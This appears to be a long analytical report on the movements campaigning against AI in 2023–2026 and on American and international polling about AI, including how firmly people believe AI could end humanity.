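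Civil society organisations wrote that the government had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" at the AI Summit, while the companies that built frontier systems were helping to shape the rules. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes Kate Bell of the TUC, who said it shouldn't "just be tech bros and politicians" who shape the future of AI. The organisations also thought the agenda gave too much attention to remote existential risks. They said AI was already harming millions of people, for example when an algorithm fired them or a lender marked them down because of their postcode.

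The government had an answer to each complaint. Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reports that Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had said only 100 people could come because the venue was small. Sunak defended the agenda in remarks quoted by Computer Weekly, telling people not to lose sleep over existential risk but saying the consequences would be so serious that governments needed a shared understanding of it.

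The small venue explains why the summit had few seats, but neither that nor Sunak's defence of the agenda explains who got them. Even a summit only about extinction would concern nurses and warehouse workers, because they would die too. The complaint about exclusion is therefore stronger than the complaint about the agenda. People who care most about extinction could also make it, including the PauseAI members who protested outside during the summit.

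The government did invite a few critical groups, including AI Now, and the signatories called civil society's involvement "selective and limited". They wanted an "equal seat at the table", meaning a share in the decision and not just a voice. The day before the summit, the three coordinating groups spoke freely at a separate forum in London, but it gave them no part in what the governments agreed.

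Unions have a better claim than most campaigners to speak for other people, because their members fund them and elect their leaders. The staff of DAIR and ControlAI are not elected, though their arguments may still be good. A union, however, speaks for its members mainly as workers, and the same people may want something different as patients or parents.

### Artists and religious bodies

IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) describes how artists have organised over copyright, jobs and creative control. Some have allied with people who fear extinction from AI. PauseAI US, which is separate from the international PauseAI group, works with representatives of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose main worries are digital copies of performers and proof of where material came from. The international group proposes a ban on training AI on copyrighted works, partly because this would slow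 progress towards superintelligence. These alliances could break up if AI companies agreed to pay for licences, since that might satisfy many artists but would not slow training.

Religious bodies share concerns with both sides of the argument between Gebru and the Future of Life Institute. In 2020 the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which Microsoft and IBM signed and which calls for transparent, inclusive and impartial systems. In a doctrinal note of January 2025, the Vatican discussed work, education and surveillance at length, but also wrote that the existential risk some researchers see in autonomous weapons deserves serious attention. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the call for a ban on superintelligence later in 2025. Churches rarely propose technical rules, but they can reach people who would never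 join an AI campaign, which helps explain why the Future of Life Institute invited faith leaders to a conference in New Orleans in 2026.

### The protests of 2026

Two people attended PauseAI's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. One of them, Joseph Miller, now directs PauseAI UK. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), he said that support had grown steadily for three years and then jumped in September 2026, after reports of AI agents hacking companies and a public warning from Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic. Tens of thousands of people signed up within days.

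Protest crowds have remained small. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that PauseAI claimed about 1,000 people for a rally on 21 November, its largest so far. Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reported hundreds in London that weekend. Two weeks later, hundreds more marched from the BBC to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, in a protest organised by the climate group Extinction Rebellion and the campaign Pull The Plug. Pull The Plug's complaints are about misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the environmental impact of data centres, though some marchers carried placards that read "Stop AI before it stops us". The campaign wants democratic oversight because it doesn't trust governments and technology companies to decide alone.

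In the United States the two kinds of campaign have begun to merge. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders founded Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that launched in August 2026. On 20 October it held a national walkout to demand a freeze on AI development. Its partners included Evitable, which focuses on extinction, as well as National Nurses United, the consumer group Public Citizen and the environmental group Food & Water Watch. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* puts AI company staff's warnings of extinction next to complaints about lost jobs, stolen work and damage to the climate.

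KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reported rallies across 50 cities and college campuses, but only about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. The organisers compared themselves to the nuclear freeze campaign, which drew a million people to Central Park in 1982.

Campaigners disagree about whether fear of extinction motivates people to join. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested campaign messages, argue that it has not produced lasting mobilisation, because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. They argue that people respond more to threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. The rush to join PauseAI in September 2026 is evidence against this view, though signing up online takes little effort and it is too early to know how many will stay. Da Rui and Fournes worry instead that a broad anti-AI movement could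 turn violent or neglect catastrophic risk, and they want PauseAI to keep its distance from groups that might encourage violence.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Gebru and her co-authors argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from everything else. If they were right, this merging of campaigns should worry people who care about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such talk distracts people in this way.

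Three online experiments between February and June 2024 involved 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants were divided into four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI as a threat to humanity, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

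The table shows the effect of reading about existential threats, in points on each scale, from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
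|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If talk of extinction distracted people, the figures in the last three rows should all be negative, but only one is. That drop of 0.42 points just missed significance after the correction, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The third result is consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely but a small one is possible. All four groups in the third experiment, including the one that had just read about the end of humanity, rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

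The participants came from Prolific, an opt-in panel, so their average level of worry is a poor guide to the whole population's. This matters less for comparisons between randomly assigned groups. A more serious limit is that they answered straight after reading a few headlines. Most had presumably seen warnings about extinction in 2023, so the experiments measured the effect of a few more headlines, not the effect of a year of such coverage. Rating scales also let people say they are very worried about everything, whereas parliaments and foundations have to choose because they have limited time and money.

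Gebru's complaint was largely about those choices, which the experiments did not measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result is evidence against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The Bletchley Park summit, for example, had 100 places and lasted two days, so time spent on the loss of control over AI could not be spent on automated firing. But Sunak might not have held a summit at all without the fear of catastrophe, in which case the unions would not have had that time anyway.

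*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little evidence in wider trends that talk of extinction distracts from AI ethics. Web searches about AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased, and AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding. This is weak evidence against distraction, because searches and funding might have grown faster if the Future of Life Institute had stayed silent. A better test would compare legislators' time and funders' money spent on each kind of harm before and after spring 2023.

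Even proof that attention had shifted to extinction risk would not settle the argument, since attention should shift if the danger is serious enough. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar* replies with the ordinary risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The rule justifies some effort on extinction even at low odds, but it doesn't determine how much, or which other work should give way.

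## What does the public think of AI?

Many Americans are uneasy about AI, and campaigners against it can appeal to that unease. About half of adults in the United States feel more concerned than excited about AI, and almost two thirds think it is developing too fast. People in much of Asia are more hopeful. Americans' answers depend heavily on their age and on exactly what pollsters ask.

### The jump in 2023

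The longest consistent American survey series comes from Pew, which asks members of its probability-based panel whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited, as reported in McClain and Park (2026), *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

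| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Almost all of the overall rise came in less than eight months. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) dates the 38 percent to mid-December 2022 and the 52 percent to the week that began on 31 July 2023. Pew changed the wording after 2021, when the question opened with a short description of AI programs, but it used the same wording in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Between those two surveys, the share with equally mixed feelings fell by ten points and the share who were mainly excited fell by five.

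OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December survey. By the next survey, GPT-4 was out and newspapers had covered both the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction, so we can't tell from the timing how much of any change came from the products and how much from the warnings. Most people had no direct experience to draw on, since only 18 percent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT in 2023, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

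Nervousness about AI also rose abroad. In Ipsos polls across about 30 countries, the share of people who said AI products make them nervous rose from 39 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, though the list of countries changed a little. These figures appear in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index.

Gallup asks Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who answered "more harm" fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Pew's figure, by contrast, hardly moved in those years.

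Both results can be right, because Pew asks how people feel about AI, while Gallup asks them to judge its effects. Someone may have disliked the spread of chatbots all along and still have noticed little damage by 2025. A journalist could also use Gallup's series to report either a sharp rise in hostility since 2025 or no change since 2023.

The share of people who expect AI to do harm is much higher when a poll offers no middle option. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults, asked only whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Fifty-five percent chose harm in March 2026, up from 44 percent in April 2025. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 percent, so part of the rise may come from people making up their minds.

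### Is AI moving too fast?

In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 adults about the speed of AI's progress. Sixty-three percent thought AI was progressing too quickly, 2 percent too slowly and 19 percent at about the right pace, while 16 percent were not sure. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll that September, 64 percent thought it was progressing too quickly, 8 percent too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace.

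The headline figures are similar, but among people who gave a view, 75 percent of Pew's respondents thought AI was moving too quickly, compared with about 66 percent of AP-NORC's. The three AP-NORC answers add up to about 97 percent, so few people could have been recorded as unsure. Unsure people may choose "about right" when a poll doesn't let them say they are unsure.

The Hugging Face breach, the AI company employees' letter and Amodei's call for a slowdown all came between the two polls. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast did not visibly change, and most of them had reached that view before the industry's leaders came to share it. The polls offered different answer options, which could hide a shift of a few points, but a large swing would probably have shown up.

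### Jobs, society and oneself

Americans have become more certain that AI will reduce the number of jobs. The figures rose in all three polls in the table, though their levels are not comparable because the polls used different wording and time spans.

| Poll | Period asked about | Earlier result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park | Next 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% |
| Gallup | Next 10 years | 73% (2025) | 79% |
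| Quinnipiac University | None stated | 56% (2025) | 70% |

Far fewer people expect to lose their own job. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 percent of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21 percent a year earlier. White-collar and blue-collar workers were about equally likely to expect fewer jobs overall, but 32 percent of white-collar workers worried about their own, compared with 22 percent of blue-collar workers. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports a higher figure for a broader question, with 41 percent of employed people worried about losing a job or having their hours cut.

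These answers can both be right. If AI eliminated one job in ten, nine in ten workers would be correct to expect that there would be fewer jobs overall and that they would keep their own.

Outside work, too, people are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40 percent of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over 20 years and 16 percent a positive one, while 31 percent expected a negative effect on themselves and 23 percent a positive one. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) also asked about the average American, surveying 2,519 adults in October 2025. Asked to rate AI's risks on a five-point scale, 49 percent chose one of the two highest ratings for society, 35 percent for the average American and 24 percent for themselves.

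People rated their own risk from AI 11 points lower than the average American's, which suggests that many consider themselves safer than other people. If they judged their own risk accurately, the two ratings should roughly match. Their ratings of benefits were similar, with 23 percent seeing large benefits for the average American and 25 percent for themselves.

### A stable outlook and a sudden local fight

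The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 42 percent expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over ten years in the first round and 39 percent in the second. The share who expected a positive impact went from 17 to 18 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in negative views runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so there was no clear change in those views.

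Many people changed their answers, but the changes largely cancelled out, so the averages were steadier than individual answers. The correlation between people's two answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else.

The share of people who opposed building new data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, in their own area rose from 49 to 61 percent in about four months. Opposition rose by about as much among the people Annenberg interviewed twice. Opponents in the Quinnipiac poll most often gave electricity costs (72 percent) and water use (64 percent) as reasons. Concern about electricity costs can evidently turn people against data centres without changing what they expect of AI.

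Annenberg also asked about AI's effect on 13 areas of life, some in each round. Medical research was the only area where more people expected good than harm, by 57 percent to 16. The areas where the most people expected harm were privacy (69 percent), children's safety online (61 percent) and jobs (58 percent).

### More use, less goodwill

Americans are using AI more but have not grown fonder of it. In Pew's surveys, the share who used chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in February 2026, although Pew changed its question slightly in between. In Quinnipiac polls taken eleven months apart, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent, and the share who expected harm from AI rose from 44 to 55 percent.

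AI use may not be growing steadily. The share of respondents who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 percent in Annenberg's first round to 21 percent in its second. Near-daily use fell from 22 to 16 percent overall and from 25 to 14 percent among adults under 30. The second round took place in summer, and some of the drop may be due to students not having essays to write.

The people who use AI most are the least negative about it. In Annenberg's second round, 54 percent of non-users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 40 percent of light users and 29 percent of heavy users. This doesn't prove that using AI reassures people, because those who already like it have more reason to use it.

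A simpler explanation is that people adopt AI because it is useful to them or because their employer expects it, without changing their opinion of how it affects everyone else. Thirty percent of adults told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, and 5 percent said chatbots hurt it.

In the Quinnipiac poll, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to be very concerned about it than people who said they knew hardly anything, by 50 percent to 31. They were also more likely to be very excited about it, by 12 percent to 3.

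### Why have young adults turned against AI?

Overall concern in Pew's polls has been flat since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good also rose, from 27 percent in 2024 to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. Results for a single age group have wide margins of error, but two pollsters are unlikely to find the same steep rise by chance.

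By most measures, young adults are now the age group most negative about AI. Forty-eight percent of them expect AI to be bad for society, compared with 37 percent of people aged 50 and over in the same Pew survey. Eom and colleagues found that 57 percent of people aged 18 to 25 saw a high risk to society, compared with 44 percent of those over 65. Questions about feelings are the exception. People over 65 are still slightly more likely than young adults to tell Pew they are more concerned than excited, and in the Quinnipiac poll the share who were very concerned barely differed between generations.

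Fear for their jobs probably isn't the main reason adults under 30 are gloomy about AI. Annenberg's figures imply that about a third of working adults under 30 worried about losing their own job or hours, compared with nearly half of those aged 30 to 49, yet the older group is no gloomier about AI. Bengio and colleagues did find some decline in demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, and the share of adults under 30 who told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent in two years. But that rise only brought them level with people aged 30 to 64.

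The pattern may differ in Europe. The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026) mentions a European Commission survey in which fears of losing work to AI were highest among younger, lower-income and less-educated workers.

In the Annenberg data, 67 percent of American adults under 30 expected AI to harm the environment, compared with 35 percent of those over 65, the widest age gap in any of the 13 areas. The gap over jobs was 19 points. Young adults were also much more pessimistic about household utility costs, education and the creative arts. McClain and Park note that adults under 30 are as likely to think chatbots hurt their own creativity as to think they help it. Young Americans also lean towards the Democratic Party, so party differences may explain part of the age gap.

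### Party, gender and education

In Pew surveys, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to feel mainly concerned about AI from 2021 until June 2025, when the parties were nearly even at 50 and 51 percent (*Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, 2026). In October 2025, Eom and colleagues found almost no difference between the parties in how much risk they thought AI posed to society.

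By 2026 Democrats had become more negative than Republicans on several questions. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Quinnipiac found that 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were very concerned about AI. The gap was only 5 points, 41 percent to 36, when Annenberg asked that summer about AI's impact on the country.

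Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats under Joe Biden, but Democrats became the more concerned party during Donald Trump's second term. This fits a familiar pattern in which people worry more about the country's direction when the other party holds the White House. Two presidencies are too few to be sure, especially since the recent polls did not all ask the same question. A majority of Republicans also think AI is moving too fast, so the parties have not divided into one for AI and one against it.

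Women are more wary of AI than men. In the Quinnipiac poll, 61 percent of women and 49 percent of men expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. For health care, the figures were 53 percent of women and 36 percent of men. Eom and colleagues found a smaller gap in perceived risk to society, with 51 percent for women and 45 percent for men.

People's hopes for AI differ more by education than their fears do. Eom and colleagues found that 48 percent of both people with no more than a high school education and people with a four-year degree saw a high risk to society, but 28 percent of those with the degree saw large benefits, compared with 21 percent of those with no more than high school. Quinnipiac similarly found that graduates and non-graduates were about equally likely to be very concerned, but 38 percent of non-graduates were not excited at all, compared with 24 percent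 of graduates.

Income makes a bigger difference. Fifty-two percent of people in households earning more than $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, twice the share in households earning less than $50,000. Among employed people, 62 percent of the richer group and 11 percent of the poorer group used AI at work. The people who expect to benefit from AI may be those who already find it useful.

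### Hope in Southeast Asia, wariness in the West

Americans are among the most concerned about AI internationally. In spring 2025, Pew asked its question about concern and excitement in 25 countries. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports country medians of 34 percent mainly concerned and 16 percent mainly excited. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at about 50 percent, and lowest in South Korea, at 16 percent, according to *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (Axios, 2025).

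Ipsos finds more positive attitudes, partly because it asks people to agree or disagree with separate statements. Its 2025 survey covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Stanford HAI reports that 59 percent of them thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55 percent in 2024, though 52 percent said the products made them nervous.

In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80 percent of respondents expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. They were also more excited than nervous about it. North Americans and Europeans were mostly less excited and more nervous than they were.

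The gap between regions is changing. The share of people who believe AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France between 2022 and 2025, while nervousness about AI rose by 14 points in India in a single year. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) finds that excitement and nervousness are nearly equal worldwide and that the same people often feel both. It also finds that Asia and Latin America are still more positive than Europe and North America.

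Workers show a similar divide. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. More than 80 percent of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of North America and Europe. Trust in AI at work was also high in those five countries, but it was only 40 to 48 percent in most Western countries.

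Online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are younger, more urban and better educated than average. In Nigeria this may have inflated the results considerably. The differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education, but that adjustment cannot add the views of people who are never online. In data on whole populations, by contrast, AI use is generally higher in richer countries.

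### What can anyone know about China?

Every available survey of China finds high optimism about AI. In 2022, 78 percent of Ipsos' Chinese respondents thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks. According to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, the figure was above 85 percent in the 2026 AI Index, compared with less than 45 percent in the United States. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* surveyed students at two elite universities and found that only about 7.5 percent believed the harms could outweigh the benefits.

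These surveys miss some of the same people. Elite students have unusually good prospects, and an online panel leaves out people without internet access, many of them old or rural. Ipsos gave the 2025 Chinese data to Stanford HAI, which warns that the data may not appear in Ipsos' own reports, so outsiders may find them hard to check. The Chinese government also promotes AI as a national priority, so some people may hesitate to criticise AI to a stranger.

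Enthusiasm can also have more than one source. The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026) describes pride in China's ability to compete with the United States and a belief that technology leads to a better life. Asterisk suggests that fear is another source. Many Chinese people remember the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and for them, optimism and fear "can look identical from the outside". Someone afraid of being left behind may hurry to learn the new tools, and a pollster who asks about use or excitement would count that person as an enthusiast.

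ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* points to growing "AI anxiety" in internet search data. Searches show that people are thinking about a subject, but they don't measure how many are afraid. Based on the surveys, urban, connected Chinese people are probably more hopeful about AI than Americans are, but there is little evidence about the rest of the country.

### Why do countries differ?

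Some of the difference between countries could come from how people answer surveys. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster presents, is stronger in some countries than in others. It may help explain why people in Japan agree less than others with most of Ipsos' statements, whether hopeful or fearful. But it doesn't seem to explain the enthusiasm in China and Indonesia, the two countries that report the most excitement. If it did, people there should also agree that AI makes them nervous, and fewer than half do.

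Low awareness could explain low concern in some places. Pew Research Center found that a median of 14 percent of adults across the 25 countries it surveyed had heard nothing about AI. But low awareness is a poor explanation for the low concern in South Korea, one of the most connected countries in the world.

Another proposed explanation is economic. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* notes that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tend to be those where people most expect it to help the national economy. Expectations about jobs also differ by country. In a 21-country survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) found respondents evenly split on whether AI would create or eliminate jobs, but 67 percent of Americans expected it to eliminate them. More than 60 percent of people in India, Nigeria, Mexico, Japan and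 South Korea expected it to create them.

Expecting AI to bring jobs and growth is already a form of optimism about AI, so it describes the difference in optimism between countries more than it explains it. Trust in government, which is high in Southeast Asia and low in the United States, has a similar problem as an explanation, because confidence that officials will handle AI well may be part of the same general optimism.

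A better candidate explanation would be something that predates people's opinions of AI, such as a rapid rise in living standards within living memory. People who have watched new technology make their families richer have some reason to expect it to happen again. That fits China, Indonesia and Malaysia, and it could fit South Korea and Singapore, which are rich now but were poor when their oldest citizens were young. It fits Italy less well, because Italy also grew fast after the Second World War, yet Italians are now as worried about AI as Americans are.

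## How many people fear that AI could end humanity, and how firm are their answers?

Between 16 and 53 percent of Americans appear to think that AI may end humanity, depending on how pollsters ask. The same company ran the polls that produced the lowest and highest figures about ten weeks apart, so changes in opinion cannot explain the range. Very few people treat the danger as a political priority.

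### What the pollsters asked

YouGov began asking about extinction in April 2023, soon after the pause letter. It asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. The same people had just answered a question that quoted the pause letter's warning of "profound risks", which might have alarmed them. After feedback from the press and social media, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adults that mentioned the pause only after the extinction question. It also let people first say that AI could not possibly end the human race, and 10 percent did. Again, 46 percent were concerned, so the earlier questions probably hadn't produced the first result.

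When YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November, 43 percent of respondents were concerned. YouGov (2025) reports 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June.

Other polls ask whether people expect extinction. In October 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 adults on behalf of Yahoo how likely several predictions were to come true at some point in the future. Fifty-three percent thought it very or somewhat likely that "AI will destroy humanity". The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in mid-2026, and Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. In an August 2025 poll, YouGov instead asked 1,128 adults to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 16 percent picked robots or AI.

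| Date | Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | Very or somewhat concerned | 46% |
| April 2023 | How likely is AI to end humanity? | At least somewhat likely | 44% |
| November 2023 | How concerned? (as above) | Very or somewhat concerned | 43% |
| March 2025 | How concerned? (as above) | Very or somewhat concerned | 37% |
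| June 2025 | How concerned? (as above) | Very or somewhat concerned | 43% |
| August 2025 | Which causes of extinction are most likely? (up to three) | Robots or AI | 16% |
| October 2025 | How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity? | Very or somewhat likely | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | Is AI likely to make humanity extinct? | Likely | 27% |

Only the question about concern has been asked for long enough to show a trend. The fall from 46 to 37 percent is too large to attribute to chance, given the size of the first poll. The 6-point rise that followed is less certain. The June 2025 poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll's was similar, the margin for the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, which is only just smaller than the rise. Either way, Americans were no more concerned about extinction in mid-2025 than in spring 2023, although AI had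 become far more capable.

### Concern is not probability

People's concern depends on how likely they think a disaster is, how bad it would be and how soon it might come. A mother who sees a 2 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within her children's lifetime may be very concerned, while someone who is sure it will happen in ten thousand years may not be concerned at all. A person who thinks the idea far-fetched may still choose "very concerned" to express that human extinction would be terrible. So the 46 percent doesn't measure how many Americans expect AI to end humanity.

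YouGov's second poll in April 2023 asked people how likely they thought each of nine possible causes of human extinction was, and how concerned they were about it. Sixty-two percent thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42 percent were concerned about it, perhaps because some believers would welcome it and nobody could prevent it. For AI the two figures happened to be close, at 44 percent for likelihood and 46 percent for concern.

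Naming a cause also seems to create some of the concern. Before YouGov mentioned any causes, 43 percent of people were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later in the same poll, 66 percent were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. People may also not have been thinking about nuclear weapons until YouGov mentioned them.

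A YouGov poll in early 2026 fits this pattern. YouGov asked 2,177 adults how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI, and 41 percent were concerned. That was slightly lower than the 43 percent for AI in June 2025, even though a question about every technology should draw more concern than one about AI alone.

In the 2023 YouGov poll, a quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. Some of them may say yes to nearly anything, as Pew found some respondents do in opt-in samples like YouGov's. Making people choose among the causes removes much of this noise.

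| Possible cause | Concerned, April 2023 | Picked among up to three, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| AI | 46% | 16% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 22% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

Letting people pick only three causes was bound to lower most of the figures, and the polls were more than two years apart. But the order also changed. More people were concerned about AI than about an asteroid, yet fewer picked AI as one of the most likely causes. The figure for nuclear war fell only a little, which suggests that people had a firmer view of it.

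### Can AI destroy humanity and still be good for it?

The 53 percent in the Yahoo poll looks less firm beside the poll's other answers. Sixty-one percent of respondents thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. Those shares add up to 124 percent, so at least 24 percent must have called both predictions likely.

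Just before the list of predictions, YouGov asked whether AI would have a mostly positive or mostly negative effect on humanity. Only 47 percent said mostly negative. So at least 6 percent of adults thought that AI was likely to destroy humanity but did not expect its effect to be mostly negative.

Part of the explanation may be that 13 percent answered "not sure" about AI's effect on humanity, while the results for the predictions include no such answer, so people who had no idea whether AI would destroy humanity had to call it likely or unlikely. Some people may also have tended to agree with whatever prediction they were shown, since between 53 and 64 percent rated each of the five as likely, including the hopeful one that AI would help cure cancer and stop climate change.

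Someone who gives each of two incompatible futures a 40 percent chance might reasonably call both "somewhat likely". If many people used the phrase that way, the poll found that about half of Americans think the danger is real, not that half expect it to happen. Only 20 percent called the destruction of humanity very likely, which is closer to the 27 percent in The Argument's poll. The questions also differed. The Argument's poll asked about extinction, which is narrower than destruction because someone might expect AI to ruin civilisation but leave survivors.

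### Likely extinction, low priority

Salience is how important an issue is to a person compared with other issues. When The Argument asked voters to name their top two issues, 6 percent included AI. Twenty-seven percent thought extinction from AI was likely, but 25 percent thought so and left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2 percent who thought extinction was likely and also named AI. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

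| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Does not think so, or is unsure | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7 percent of the voters who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27) named AI as a top issue, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else (4 out of 73). These figures are rough because of rounding, but thinking that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have had almost no effect on whether people made AI a priority.

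Jain's title says these voters "don't care", but there are other explanations. Some may expect extinction centuries from now, which would make it reasonable to put food prices first. Others may think no politician can do anything about it. Still, if a quarter of voters firmly believed AI would wipe out humanity within their lifetimes, many more of them would surely name it.

AI has become more important to voters, but it still ranks below most other issues. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) ranks it 29th out of 39 issues but finds that it gained more importance over the previous year than any other. The firm's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) puts AI 30th out of 40. The firm used a method called maxdiff, in which people pick the most and least important of a few issues at a time, and the pollster combines their choices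 into a single ranking. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* stressed that AI had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion.

After the Hugging Face breach and the executives' calls for a slowdown, Americans still ranked other issues above AI in the autumn. In late October, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reported that inflation mattered more to Americans than at any other time in its four years as their top issue. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026), written for Gallup, reported that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that AP-NORC found the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. EconoTimes' *October Poll Finds Economy and Living Costs Nearly Tied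 for U.S. Midterms* (2026) described an October survey of 1,119 adults in which 85 percent cited the economy, 84 percent living costs and 64 percent the war.

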